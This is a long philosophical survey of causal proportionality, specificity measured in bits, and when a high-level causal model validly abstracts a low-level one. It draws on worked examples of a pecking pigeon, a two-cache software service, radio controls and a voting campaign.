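The table above clearly favors red/not red over scarlet/cyan, but only because exhaustiveness is among the conditions. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that Woodward's 2010 wording does not include it. Under that wording, a causal claim must convey accurate information about when each state of the effect will occur, and no alternative states of the cause may leave the effect unchanged. She reads this as requiring the values of cause and effect to match one to one. Scarlet/cyan meets that requirement, since scarlet goes with pecking and cyan with not pecking, so the condition gives no reason to prefer red/not red.

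The same point applies beyond colours. If a car crashes on a bend at 50 miles per hour and would have made it round at 20, a variable with just those two speeds as values matches crashing and not crashing as well as "over 30 or not" does. Franklin-Hall points out that one can always construct such a variable, as fine-grained as one likes, from the exact state that preceded the event and another exact state that would have prevented it.

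Similarly, an engineer working on the two-cache service might report that increasing cache 1 from 10 to 20 gigabytes, while keeping cache 2 at 10, cuts latency by 40 milliseconds. The report is correct, and each of the two settings corresponds to one of the two latencies, but the manager can't work out from it what any other purchase would do.

McDonald's reply differs from Fang and Zhang's. In *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, McDonald holds that a causal variable must be exhaustive before anyone asks whether it is proportional. A variable is exhaustive if it takes one of its values in every possibility under consideration. The scarlet/cyan variable is not exhaustive when a target could also be beige or olive green. But if the targets come from a local factory that makes paint chips only in scarlet and cyan, the variable is exhaustive, and in that case it is proportional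 to Sophie's pecking.

On McDonald's account, the proportional cause depends on both the effect and the range of possibilities. The rule that engineers divide new memory equally between the caches plays the same role as the factory in the paint example. While everyone follows it, total cache size M fits latency L perfectly, because L = 200 − 2.5·M.

Fang and Zhang argue that red/not red is the better choice because it is more informative. They build on causal feature learning, which groups micro-states by their effects, and use the idea of one variable refining another. X′ refines X if every value of X′ guarantees some value of X, and every value of X is guaranteed by some value of X′. Scarlet guarantees red and cyan guarantees not red, so scarlet/cyan refines red/not red. Scarlet/crimson does not, because neither shade guarantees not red.

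A cause variable is proportional to an effect if each of its values has one definite effect and no coarser variable also meets this condition. The first requirement, which is the previous section's test, rules out variables that are too general, and the second rules out variables that are too specific. Scarlet/cyan meets the first requirement but isn't proportional, because red/not red also meets it and is coarser.

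Fang and Zhang then prove that if X has definite effects on Y and makes a difference to it, the same is true of every refinement of X. A finer value guarantees its coarser value, and the coarser value has the same effect however it comes about, so the finer value must have that effect too. So if two coarse values have different effects, the finer values of one have different effects from the finer values of the other. "Red/not red causes pecking" therefore entails the corresponding claims about scarlet/cyan, crimson/amber and many other pairs, but none of those claims entails the one about red.

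The theorem also implies that if the monkey's intention is a definite cause of its reaching, the firing patterns that refine the intention are causes too. On this account, a proportional cause therefore never excludes the physical cause underlying it.

The converse of the theorem is false, because coarsening can destroy a definite effect, as it does when c1 and c2 become M. Fang and Zhang discuss a case from Larry Shapiro and Elliott Sober (2007) in which half the realizations of a macro-state give the effect a probability of 0.3 and the other half a probability of 0.9. An experimenter who brings about the macro-state through an even mixture of these realizations will see a probability of 0.6. If the alternative macro-state also gives 0.6, she will conclude that the macro-variable makes no difference. Fang and Zhang reply that her conclusion holds only for her way of setting the macro-variable.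 Someone who brought about the same macro-state through the 0.9 realizations would see a large effect.

The coarse claim is more informative only within limits, some of which Fang and Zhang acknowledge. A detailed account of how light on the retina leads to pecking includes much that "red causes pecking" leaves out, and their theorem doesn't apply to that comparison. To use the coarse claim, a listener must also know which fine states each coarse value covers. Anyone can tell that scarlet is a red, but an engineer who hears that a "heavily loaded" module causes timeouts can't infer anything about a particular server without knowing how much load counts as heavy.

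### Red targets, food and tickling

Once a broad variable beats a narrow one, it is hard to say how broad a variable should be. Several philosophers, including Shapiro and Sober (2012), object that proportionality favours gerrymandered causes, and Franklin-Hall develops the objection in most detail. Sophie would also peck if someone gave her food, tickled her chin or stimulated her cerebellum with an electrode. Consider a variable with one value for "red target, or food, or tickling, or electrical stimulation" and another for "none of these". It matches pecking and not pecking one to one, and it covers circumstances that red/not red leaves out. If covering more is better, this variable should give the best explanation of why Sophie pecked at the scarlet target. But nobody would offer that explanation, because it barely narrows down what happened.

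Ecologists explain a fall in rabbit numbers by a rise in fox numbers. Franklin-Hall points out that a flood, hunters, rabbit influenza or an earthquake that collapsed the warrens would also have reduced the rabbits. If we always preferred broader causes, we would therefore have to replace "more foxes" with a list of everything that could have reduced the rabbits.

She considers whether stability could count against the long list. A causal relationship is more stable if fewer background conditions have to hold. Red targets produce pecking only if there is light and the nerves from the eye are intact, while food might need moving air to carry its smell. The long list depends on all of these conditions, so it is less stable than red alone. But one can write the conditions into the list ("a red target in good light with working nerves, or food with enough moving air, or …"). The resulting variable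 depends on no background conditions and meets every criterion perfectly, although no scientist would use it.

Some philosophers reply by restricting which variables are eligible. Yablo suggested trading proportionality off against naturalness, David Lewis's term for how far a property marks a real division in the world. "Red or tickled" is presumably not very natural. Critics find naturalness mysterious, and it does not always give the expected answer. Ezra Rubenstein reports an argument from Verónica Gómez Sánchez about a pigeon that pecks at red things and at yellow things. Suppose physicists discovered that red and yellow objects, and no others, reflect a special kind of photon to which the pigeon's eye does not respond. "Red or yellow" would then mark a natural division, but it would explain the pecking no better than before. Franklin-Hall worries that if philosophers find out which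 variables are natural by looking at which ones scientists use, they have described scientific practice without explaining it.

A related proposal requires that the realizations of a cause resemble one another or work through similar processes. Strevens measures this similarity in terms of fundamental physics. Ezra Rubenstein, in *Cohesive proportionality* (2023), prefers to measure it at the higher level, where two shades of red count as similar because they are close in colour. The higher-level measure seems more useful for software, since two programs can do the same job with little in common at the level of transistors.

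McDonald relies on a second condition, exclusivity, which requires that a variable take at most one of its values at a time, so things that could happen together belong in separate variables. She uses it to defend the ordinary claim that drinking hemlock killed Socrates. The objection is that he would also have died if he had eaten it, so the proportional cause should be "consuming hemlock" and the ordinary claim is false. McDonald replies that a person can both eat and drink hemlock, so eating and drinking need a variable each. With eating held fixed at "no", Socrates dies if he drinks and survives if he doesn't. If his jailer could afford either the leaves or the drink but not both, and Socrates was bound to get one of them, "consuming hemlock" would be the right description, and ordinary speakers would probably agree.

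Her condition separates red targets from tickling, since a trainer can tickle Sophie while showing her something red. But Fang and Zhang suggest a way around it in a footnote responding to a similar reply from Thomas Blanchard (2020). One can define the broad variable as "a red target, or tickling without a red target". Its two parts can't happen together, and it covers exactly the same situations as before.

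Fang and Zhang see nothing wrong with calling the broad cause "red or tickled" proportional if tickling is among the things that might happen. In that case "not red" has no single definite effect, because Sophie pecks at a green target when someone tickles her. They think the original story tacitly leaves tickling out, so that only the target's colour varies and red/not red is the proportional variable.

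This seems right, but it doesn't give a trainer a reason to keep the target and tickling separate when both are possible. Woodward's advice does, because he recommends separate variables for things that a person can change independently and that work through different pathways. The trainer would then have one variable for the target and one for tickling, with Sophie pecking if either is present. She could predict everything she could with the combined variable, and also what happens when she removes the target but keeps tickling. A combined variable can also have ambiguous effects on outcomes other than pecking. For example, food makes Sophie less hungry and a red target does not, so "red or food" has a definite effect on whether she pecks but an ambiguous effect on her hunger.

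### Permission without a requirement

Woodward has since changed his account. According to Ezra Rubenstein, the later version drops the parsimony condition, so a variable is no longer worse for having several values with the same effect. A causal claim is now worse only if it gets some dependence wrong or leaves some out. Scarlet/cyan still does badly, because it omits how Sophie responds to every other colour. But a variable that lists every shade separately omits nothing and does as well as red/not red, so proportionality permits the coarse description without requiring it.

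Some think this gives up the aim of proportionality, which for many philosophers was to show that explanations in biology, psychology or economics can be better than explanations in physics, and not merely easier to produce. In Hilary Putnam's example, a square peg will not fit a round hole. The shapes seem to explain this better than the position of every atom in the peg does. Without parsimony, though, the atomic account satisfies proportionality best. Woodward's answer, as Ezra Rubenstein reports it, is that nobody knows the exact physical state of the peg, so the high-level explanations are the best ones people can actually give.

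This is a retreat for a philosopher who hoped to prove that high-level explanations are better in themselves, although Fang and Zhang's theorem offers a replacement, since it favours the coarse variable even when the fine one is available. The manager of the caches needs to know only that she can ignore the serial numbers without making any mistake about latency, and Woodward's later account still gives her that. The effort of collecting them is reason enough to leave them out.

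*Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* points out that people often accept, for the sake of simplicity, a coarse variable that gets a few cases wrong, which Woodward's account does not allow. Other writers use information theory to measure how much of a cause's detail is surplus, and their measures also apply to specificity, or how finely a cause controls its effect.

### The effect has a grain too

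Red fits Sophie's behavior only because the effect considered so far is whether she pecks. Suppose she pecks harder at scarlet than at other reds. If the trainer wants to predict how hard the same bird pecks at the same targets, "red" no longer has one definite effect, and the right variable has three values: scarlet, another red, and not red.

Confusing two descriptions of an effect can make a chain of true causal claims lead to a false one. In a well-known case from Michael McDermott (1995), a dog bites a terrorist's right hand, so he pushes a detonator with his left hand, and the bomb explodes. Each link seems true, but the bite did not cause the explosion. The bite explains why he used his *left* hand, while the explosion depends only on his pushing the button with either hand. The two links depend on descriptions of the middle event at different levels of detail. Likewise, a programmer's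 change may cause a cache to discard its entries in a new order, and discarded entries may cause slow requests, but it doesn't follow that the change made any request slow, because the old order might have discarded just as many useful entries.

In the two-cache service, the level of detail of the effect determines the level of detail of the cause. For each effect, we group the pairs of cache sizes that give the same result. Since L = 200 − 4·c1 − c2, two pairs give the same latency exactly when they have the same weighted total W = 4·c1 + c2. W is the single number the manager was looking for when M didn't work.

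| Effect of interest | Coarsest cause with one definite effect |
| --- | --- |
| Hourly bill | M = c1 + c2 |
| Latency in milliseconds | W = 4·c1 + c2 |
| Whether latency is at most 150 ms | Whether W is at least 50 |
| Latency and bill together | c1 and c2 separately |

The last row follows because the two totals determine the cache sizes, with c1 = (W − M)/3 and c2 = M − c1. Each effect has its own one-number summary, but someone who cares about both effects needs the full description.

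Describing an effect more finely never allows a coarser description of its cause. If two states of the caches have the same effect on latency in milliseconds, they also have the same effect on whether latency is at most 150 milliseconds, so states that can be grouped together for the finer effect can always be grouped together for the coarser one. The reverse can fail. For example, caches of 10 and 10 gigabytes and caches of 20 and 10 gigabytes both meet the 150-millisecond target, but their latencies differ by 40 milliseconds.

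If the manager replaces M with W on her weekly report, she will predict latency correctly whatever her engineers do to the caches. But she may not notice that W isn't enough to predict cost. W is 50 both for caches of 10 and 10 gigabytes and for caches of 12 and 2, although the first pair costs 60 dollars an hour and the second costs 42.

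## How finely a cause controls its effect: specificity

A manager who knows only whether the weighted total W is at least 50 can choose whether latency stays within 150 milliseconds, while one who knows W itself can choose the latency to the millisecond. This difference in how finely the two variables control latency is usually called specificity.

In a 2010 paper on causation in biology, Woodward distinguished two things that scientists call specificity. One is fine control, where many values of the cause produce many different values of the effect. The other is having few side effects, where the cause changes one thing and leaves the rest alone. Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, give the example of a gene that affects an organism's colour and no other trait. A cause can have either property without the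 other, as the controls of an imaginary radio show.

| Control | What it lets the listener choose | What else it changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tuning dial | one of 32 stations | nothing |
| Mute button | sound or silence | nothing |
| Supply voltage | many levels of loudness | the display, the clock, the life of the parts |
| Power switch | sound or silence | the display and the clock |

Someone steering a system needs fine control, because a setting that can only move latency from 150 to 110 milliseconds can't be used to get 130. Someone trying not to break a system needs a control with few side effects, and would prefer the mute button to the voltage knob, however many levels the knob has. Side effects are not always a drawback. Woodward notes that smoking is a better target for public health because it has many effects and nearly all of them are bad.

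### Measuring control in bits

Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, measure fine control with information theory. The starting point is entropy, which is the uncertainty about a variable's value:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y)·log₂ p(y)

The unit is the bit, the uncertainty that the answer to one fair yes-or-no question removes. A variable with 2 equally likely values has 1 bit of entropy, one with 8 has 3 bits, and one with 32 has 5. The specificity of a cause X for an effect Y is the amount by which setting X reduces the uncertainty about Y:

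I(Y; X̂) = H(Y) − H(Y | X̂)

The hat marks an intervention, so the last term is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after someone sets X. Without the hat, the formula gives ordinary mutual information, which can be large for two variables that merely share a cause. The hat also makes the measure asymmetric. Setting the dial determines which station the radio plays, but forcing a station's signal into the loudspeaker gives no information about where the dial points.

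The tuning dial carries 5 bits about the station if all 32 stations are equally likely, and the mute button carries 1 bit about whether there is sound. More positions do not always mean more control. *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* describes a ten-position dial that controls a light bulb, which is on in five positions and off in the other five. If the positions are equally likely, the dial carries 1 bit about the bulb, the same as an ordinary switch.

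Lüchinger (2022), in *Searching Probabilistic Difference-Making within Specificity*, describes a switch with three positions, two of which turn the bulb on. The switch gives complete control over whether the bulb is on. But if the positions are equally likely, the bulb is on two thirds of the time, so its entropy, H(Y), is only 0.92 bits, and the switch carries only 0.92 bits of information about the bulb. Dividing this information by H(Y) corrects for the lower entropy and gives 1, the highest possible score. A switch that leaves the bulb on or off at random in every position scores 0.

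Specificity in bits depends on how many alternatives a cause can select among, not on how large its effect is. Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, considers cases in which the presence of one protein triggers the formation of an entire body part. Biologists call such a cause permissive, whereas an instructive cause influences what forms. Because the protein is either present or absent, it carries at most 1 bit, even if it has a large effect on the organism.

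Researchers outside philosophy have also used the measure. According to Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), researchers in interpretable machine learning drew on it in 2023 to define causal information gain, which can help identify the variables in a structural causal model that give the most control over a target.

### DNA, RNA polymerase and splicing

A cell makes messenger RNA (mRNA) by using the enzyme RNA polymerase to copy a stretch of DNA. In animals and plants, the cell then cuts some segments out of the copy and joins the rest, sometimes in different combinations (alternative splicing). The DNA, the polymerase and the splicing machinery are all causes of the finished mRNA, but biologists tend to treat DNA as special. Some philosophers have defended this by arguing that DNA is a more specific cause than the others.

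Griffiths and colleagues tested the idea by calculating the specificity of coding DNA and other factors in a simple model of mRNA production. They found that a cause's specificity is not well defined without a probability distribution over its states. An invented gene shows how much the distribution matters. The gene has 16 equally likely versions, and the cell can splice each one in 4 equally likely ways, independently of the version. If the polymerase is absent, the cell makes no mRNA. The table gives how many bits of information each cause carries about which mRNA molecule, if any, the cell makes.

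| Situation | Polymerase | DNA | Splicing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gene versions vary, polymerase present half the time | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Gene versions vary, polymerase always present | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| One gene version, polymerase present half the time | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The biochemistry is the same in every row. The first two rows could describe a population of different organisms, where DNA is the most specific cause. The last row is closer to the cells of a single body, which nearly all carry the same DNA. In that row, differences in DNA explain none of the differences in mRNA between cells, and splicing explains some of them.

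In *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, Weber accepts that Griffiths and colleagues found important challenges to singling out genetic causes in this way, but argues that the challenges can be met. Any such reply has to defend one distribution as the biologically relevant one, because the formula doesn't determine which distribution to use.

### Which ratio measures proportionality

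The same quantities can measure how much of a cause's detail is surplus. Suppose a pigeon that pecks only at red sees one of eight equally likely shades, four of them red. The shade has 3 bits of entropy, while redness (red or not red) and pecking (whether the pigeon pecks) have 1 bit each. Shade and redness each determine whether the pigeon pecks, so each carries 1 bit of information about pecking. The information per bit of the cause's entropy is therefore 1/3 for shade and 1 for redness, which agrees with the judgment that "red" is the proportional description.

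Gebharter and Eronen use a different ratio for proportionality. They divide the information by the joint entropy of cause and effect, which is the uncertainty about both together:

PROP = I(Y; X̂) / H(Y, X̂)

For the pigeon this also gives 1/3 and 1, because the shade fully determines the pecking. The two ratios differ when the effect is partly random. Gebharter and Eronen compare three patterns in which all values are equally likely.

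| Pattern | Bits carried | Divided by H(effect) | Divided by H(cause) | Divided by joint entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four cause values, each with its own effect value | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four cause values, two for each of two effect values | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two cause values, each leading at random to one of two effect values of its own | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

Gebharter and Eronen measure control by dividing the information by the effect's entropy. In the bottom row this gives 1/2, because setting the cause can only narrow four outcomes down to two. Information per bit of cause is still 1 there, its maximum. That measure drops when the cause contains surplus detail but not when control over the effect is incomplete, whereas Woodward's 2010 definition of proportionality rules out both.

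It is less clear what Pocheville, Griffiths and Stotz (2017) proposed in *Comparing Causes*, because later writers report it differently. According to Gebharter and Eronen, a cause is most proportional when I(Y; X̂) is as large as possible and H(X̂ | Y), the uncertainty about the cause that remains once the effect is known, is as small as possible. This makes redness more proportional than shade, because the remaining uncertainty is 0 bits for redness and 2 bits for shade. According to *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, the proposed measure is mutual information, which is the same for shade and redness. Neither account attributes information per bit of cause to the 2017 paper.

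In *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*, Bourrat (2019) argues that earlier measures mostly captured only one of two concepts of specificity. His measure adds H(Y | X̂) to H(X̂ | Y), so it is zero when the values of the cause and effect correspond one to one. Gebharter and Eronen show that dividing it by the joint entropy gives 1 − PROP.

A cause whose values match its effect's values one-to-one can still have many side effects. Each of these formulas covers only one cause and one effect, so a setting could score 1 for latency and also corrupt the billing records. To check for side effects, an engineer would have to calculate the information the setting carries about billing, logging and everything else she wants to leave alone, and she can only do that for outcomes she has thought to list.

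### A summary cannot carry more than what it summarizes

For one effect, a coarse variable can be more proportional than the fine variables beneath it. Gebharter and Eronen ask whether it can also give more control, and prove that it can't. Let X be a micro-variable, A a macro-variable whose value X fixes, and B the effect. Then

I(B; X̂) = I(B; Â) + I(B; X̂ | Â)

The last term is what the fine detail in X adds once the coarse value A is known. It is never negative, so A can be at most as specific as X. The equation holds because A affects B only through X and therefore adds nothing once X is known.

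The two caches give an example. Suppose engineers set each cache to 10 or 20 gigabytes, with all four combinations equally likely.

| c1 | c2 | M | Latency (ms) | Bill ($/hour) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 150 | 60 |
| 20 | 10 | 30 | 110 | 90 |
| 10 | 20 | 30 | 140 | 90 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | 100 | 120 |

The pair of sizes carries 2 bits of information about latency. The total M carries 1.5, because M is 30 in half the cases, and latency can then be either 110 or 140. M and the pair both carry 1.5 bits about the bill. The macro-variable loses no information about an effect exactly when different realizations of the same value have the same effect.

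The defence of mental causes assumes that details of the neural realization seldom matter, which Gebharter and Eronen doubt. If a mental state leads to another with probability 0.7 when one neural pattern realizes it and 0.69 when another does, the second state depends on the neural details even when the first is fixed. Brains are complicated enough to make such small differences likely.

They also construct a case in which proportionality and control favour different variables. Four equally likely neural states give a later mental state probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. The first two realize one earlier mental state and the last two realize another. The earlier mental state is slightly more proportional to the later one than the neural state is (0.085 against 0.069), but it has less control, removing 15.8% of the uncertainty about the later state against 19.5%. They conclude that proportionality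 cannot show that mental causes have powers their neural realizers lack. They object to List and Menzies's view that causes must be proportional because it would rule out all but one of several factors that jointly produce an effect, and because arbitrarily small differences in score would decide what counts as a cause.

On one reading, Woodward's later version of proportionality requires only the greatest control over the effect, so a macro-variable satisfies it only if it loses no information about the effect. A small loss may still be harmless. *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* gives the example of a cigarette brand that is slightly more carcinogenic than the rest. A variable that records the brand carries more information about cancer than "smoker or non-smoker" does, but the difference doesn't matter to someone who has decided to avoid cancer by not smoking.

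### The limit depends on matched interventions

The proof compares A and X under one distribution of interventions. Gebharter and Eronen set the probability of each value to how often it occurs without intervention, and each value of A comes about through its usual mixture of realizations. Other choices can seem to reverse the result.

Suppose that two of the eight shades are red, and that one experimenter picks among the eight at random. The bird pecks a quarter of the time, so pecking has 0.81 bits of entropy, and shade carries all of it. A second experimenter tosses a coin to decide between red and not red, and only then picks a shade. She finds that redness carries 1 bit, which is more than her colleague found for shade. But she has also been choosing shades, each red one a quarter of the time and each other shade a twelfth of the time, and under her distribution shade carries 1 bit too.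 Her extra 0.19 bits come from the coin. (Effective information, a measure that sets every state at a given level equally often, introduces this kind of mismatch by design.)

The distribution also determines how much information a summary loses. If engineers always keep the caches equal and choose between 10 and 20 gigabytes for each, M carries 1 bit about latency, as much as the pair of sizes does. If they choose the two sizes independently, M loses the half bit calculated above. Past frequencies are therefore a poor guide for someone planning a change that nobody has made before, who needs a distribution over the changes that people might make. A setting that has always had the same value carries 0 bits on the historical distribution, as DNA does among the cells of one body, yet changing it might stop the service.

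### Fine control and stability

Lüchinger points out that stability, unlike specificity and proportionality, depends on background conditions as well as on the cause and the effect. Finer control is often less stable, as the radio example shows. Suppose the same 32 networks broadcast in every city, but at different positions on the dial. A listener who knows which city she is in has 5 bits of control over which network she hears. If she could be in either of two cities whose dials differ at every position, her control falls to 4 bits, because each position could bring in either of two networks. If she could be in any of 32 cities, and a given position brings in a different network in each, the dial gives her no control over which network she hears, while the mute button still gives her 1 bit of control over whether she hears anything.

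Latency is similar. If users' habits change so that a gigabyte in cache 1 saves 2 milliseconds instead of 4, ten more gigabytes will save 20 milliseconds, not the 40 the manager predicted, though the prediction that the service will get faster will still be right. The vaguer claim may be more useful to someone who has to act across many conditions, while someone who can check the conditions first may do better with the exact one.

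Specificity and stability tend to compete, but not always. Temperature and pressure take many values and control one another finely, and the relation between them holds for a vast range of molecular arrangements. In his reply to *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, Woodward uses them as an example of coarse variables that capture virtually all the relevant information from the lower level. He also holds that whether the stable relationships in a given system lie at a fine or a coarse level is an empirical question.

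Adding a variable can sometimes provide both stability and specificity. Woodward observes that causes that are unstable and unspecific individually can be stable and specific in combination. The dial position and the name of the city together determine the network wherever the listener is, which restores all 5 bits. In the service, the manager could track users' habits alongside the cache sizes, but she would have one more thing to measure and would need to know in advance that habits were what could change.

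## When a high-level causal model is a valid summary of a low-level one

The manager of the two-cache service uses a high-level causal model when she predicts, from her weekly report of M, L and B, what would happen if someone changed M. Her engineers use a low-level model that contains both cache sizes. Her model is a valid summary of theirs, called a causal abstraction, if changes in her model have the same effects as the matching changes in theirs.

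Testing the summary means computing the result of a change in two ways. For example, an engineer could set the caches to 20 and 10 gigabytes. The first way is to make this change in the low-level model and translate the resulting state into the high-level variables, which gives M = 30, a latency of 110 milliseconds and a bill of 90 dollars. The second is to translate the change itself into do(M = 30) and run the high-level model. If both give the same numbers, the summary passes for this change. It is valid if it passes for every allowed intervention.

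The equation B = 3·M is valid for the bill whatever sizes the engineers choose. No equation can be valid for latency, because do(M = 30) is ambiguous and the high-level model assigns it only one latency.

### Exact transformations

Rubenstein and colleagues turned the two-route test into a definition that uses two translations. The abstraction map τ gives the high-level state for each low-level state. For the caches, τ(c1, c2, L, B) = (c1 + c2, L, B). The other map, ω, gives the high-level intervention for each allowed low-level intervention. Let x be the low-level state and y the high-level state. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level one if, for every allowed low-level intervention i,

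p(τ(x) | do(i)) = p(y | do(ω(i))).

The equation compares probabilities because either model may have random inputs, such as the number of users who turn up.

The map ω must be surjective and order-preserving. Surjective means that every high-level intervention is the translation of at least one low-level intervention. Otherwise the high-level model could contain changes that nobody can carry out. Order-preserving means that if one low-level change includes another, as setting both caches includes setting cache 2, the translation of the larger change includes the translation of the smaller one.

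An example from Rubenstein and colleagues, recast in terms of caches, shows why the order matters. Suppose cache 1 stays at 1 gigabyte unless someone changes it, while cache 2 grows and shrinks with demand. An engineer who sets cache 2 to zero makes the total 1, so ω could translate her change as do(M = 1). If she then sets cache 1 to zero, the total is 0, and ω could translate the two changes together as do(M = 0). Each translation passes the two-route test for the bill. But the engineer has only added to her earlier change, while do(M = 0) contradicts do(M = 1). A manager who logged the high-level interventions would wrongly conclude that she had reversed her earlier change.

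If both conditions hold, the manager can predict the effect of one change, and then of a second change on top of it, without going back to the low-level model. Exact transformations also chain together. If a model of modules is an exact transformation of a model of functions, and a model of services is an exact transformation of the model of modules, then the model of services is an exact transformation of the model of functions.

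Rubenstein and colleagues prove that some common simplifications are exact. A modeller can leave out any variable that affects nothing else in the model. If the model has no causal loops, she can also leave out any variable that no allowed intervention sets, such as an intermediate step in a long calculation. But leaving out a variable that affects several others makes the unexplained variation in those others correlated, as happens with latency and error rates when a model omits traffic.

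Another simplification replaces a process that unfolds over time with its long-run behaviour. Suppose a service receives 120 new requests each minute plus a retry for half of the previous minute's failures, and half of each minute's requests fail in the next minute. The numbers settle at 160 requests and 80 failures. The settled state satisfies requests = 120 + failures/2 and failures = requests/2, so each variable is a cause of the other. These equations are a valid summary of the minute-by-minute process for interventions that hold a variable fixed indefinitely. If engineers suppress all failures from now on, requests settle at 120, as the first equation predicts, but the summary does not cover a fix that lasts only one minute.

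### The averaging condition

Replacing several causes with their average, or their total, is exact only under a condition on the coefficients. In the theorem of Rubenstein and colleagues, each of m effects is a weighted sum of n causes, plus noise. Write the weights as a table with one row for each effect and one column for each cause. If every column has the same sum a, the average effect depends only on the average cause:

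average effect = (a·n/m) · average cause + average noise

(Rubenstein and colleagues print the slope as a/m, mistakenly leaving out n.) The allowed interventions set all the causes at once, all the effects at once, or both.

The service has two caches, so n = 2. For the bill alone, m = 1 and both columns equal 3. The slope is 3·2/1 = 6 dollars per gigabyte of average cache size, which is the same as 3 dollars per gigabyte of total cache size M. For latency, the columns are −4 and −1. Because they differ, M is not a valid summary for latency.

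The condition constrains only the column sums, so the causes can have different effects. Suppose adding a gigabyte to cache 1 speeds up searches by 4 milliseconds and does nothing for checkouts, while adding a gigabyte to cache 2 speeds up searches by 1 millisecond and checkouts by 3. The effect of total cache size on either latency alone is ambiguous, because it depends on which cache grows. But both columns sum to −4, so each extra gigabyte lowers the average of the two latencies by 2 milliseconds, whichever cache it is added to.

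The manager's earlier remedies for latency, tracking W instead of M and splitting memory equally, both give valid summaries. Splitting memory equally reduces the number of allowed interventions, and a deployment tool can enforce the equal split.

| High-level equation | Allowed interventions | Valid? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B = 3·M | set the caches to any two sizes | Yes |
| L = 200 − 2.5·M | set the caches to any two sizes | No |
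| L = 200 − 2.5·M | set the caches to two equal sizes | Yes |
| L = 200 − W, where W = 4·c1 + c2 | set the caches to any two sizes | Yes |

If the list of interventions includes leaving the system alone, the summary must be correct for that case too. Suppose the caches have 12 and 8 gigabytes because someone sized them by hand before the team adopted the tool. Latency is then 144 milliseconds, but the equation for equal caches gives 150. The manager's summary is therefore wrong about the service as it stands today, although it will be right about every deployment the tool makes.

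### Ninety-nine voters

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives an example of a summary that is valid only because the list of interventions is short. A campaign can run either, both or neither of two advertisements to persuade 99 people to vote for a proposition. The low-level model has a variable for each advertisement, each person's vote, and the total number of votes in favour. The voters fall into three groups of 33, such as older wealthy voters, and members of the same group are equally likely to respond to any given choice of advertisements. The high-level model replaces the 99 votes with the number in favour in each group, and the total with a variable for which side won.

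If the only allowed interventions are to run or not run each advertisement, the high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level one. A campaign manager can use it to choose advertisements without knowing how any individual will vote.

Suppose a canvasser can persuade one person, voter 3, to vote in favour, and each voter in voter 3's group would otherwise have done so with probability 1/2. The group's count then averages 17 instead of 16.5, and it can be anything from 1 to 33. No high-level intervention has this effect. Setting the group's count would fix it at one number, and doing nothing would leave the average at 16.5. So this low-level change has no translation, and adding it to the list makes the summary invalid.

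Allowing other low-level changes keeps the summary valid as long as those changes fit the groups it uses. If someone could fix the votes of all 33 members of a group at once, that would correspond to setting the group's count in the high-level model, which would still give the right winner.

### Ruling out summaries that pass by accident

Some pairs of models meet the definition of an exact transformation although nobody would call either a summary of the other. Beckers and Halpern therefore propose a series of stricter definitions.

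**Uniform transformation.** The two-route test can pass for unrelated models, such as a model of a thermostat and a model of an election. If neither model allows interventions and the background conditions of both are certain, only one state of each model ever occurs. The test then has a single case to check, and it passes if τ maps every thermostat state to the election state that occurs. It also passes if τ instead maps every election state to the thermostat state that occurs.

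The manager could face a more realistic version of this. If her caches had all been the same size last month and nobody had been allowed to change them, L = 200 − 2.5·M would have been exact. But for caches of 20 and 0 gigabytes, the formula gives 150 milliseconds when the true latency is 120.

A uniform transformation has to be exact for every probability distribution over the low-level model's background conditions, although the high-level distribution can differ in each case. Beckers and Halpern show that this is equivalent to having a function that maps each low-level background condition to a high-level one so that, for every allowed intervention, intervening on the low-level model and then translating the result gives the same state as translating the intervention and applying it to the high-level model. This excludes pairs of models that match only because their disagreements under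 individual conditions cancel out for a particular distribution.

A modeller can still choose ω to suit her purposes. Suppose that in one system a second database copies the first, and the only allowed intervention is to write a value to the first. In another system the two databases are independent, and the only allowed intervention is to write the same value to both. Let τ leave every state as it is, and let ω map writing a value to the first database to writing that value to both. Each model is then a uniform transformation of the other, even though the first database affects the second in only one of them.

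Beckers and Halpern remove this freedom by making τ determine ω. Their definition translates a low-level intervention by applying τ to every low-level state in which the chosen variables have the chosen values. If the results are exactly the high-level states in which certain high-level variables have certain values, the translation is to set those variables to those values. Otherwise, the intervention has no translation.

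Suppose each cache can hold up to 30 gigabytes. Setting them to 20 and 10 leaves only the high-level state M = 30, so it translates to do(M = 30). Setting cache 1 alone to 20 leaves totals from 20 to 50, which is neither a single total nor every total, so it has no translation. The size limit matters because without it, emptying cache 1 would leave every total possible, and the rule would translate it as doing nothing, even though it lowers the total.

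A high-level model could also include parts that correspond to nothing in the low-level model. For example, a modeller could add an "emergency mode" variable that τ sets to "off" for every low-level state, then invent any behaviour for when it is on. The two-route test would never check that behaviour. An abstraction therefore requires τ to be surjective, so that every high-level state summarizes at least one low-level state. The allowed high-level interventions must also be exactly the translations of the allowed low-level ones.

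**Strong abstraction.** The modeller still chooses which low-level interventions to allow. A strong abstraction must be valid when every low-level intervention that has a high-level translation is allowed, and those translations must include every possible high-level intervention.

Beckers and Halpern give an abstract example of an invalid summary, which can be illustrated with two services that run on separate servers and share a backup. A service is up if its own server or the backup is up, and the high-level model records only whether each service is up. Switching off the backup still leaves every combination of "up" and "down" possible, so it counts as doing nothing under their rule for translating low-level interventions into high-level ones. If each of the three machines is independently down half the time, both services are down 1/8 of the time with no intervention and 1/4 of the time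 with the backup switched off. A high-level model can't give both figures as the result of doing nothing. The summary would be a valid abstraction, though not a strong one, if every allowed intervention included switching the backup off.

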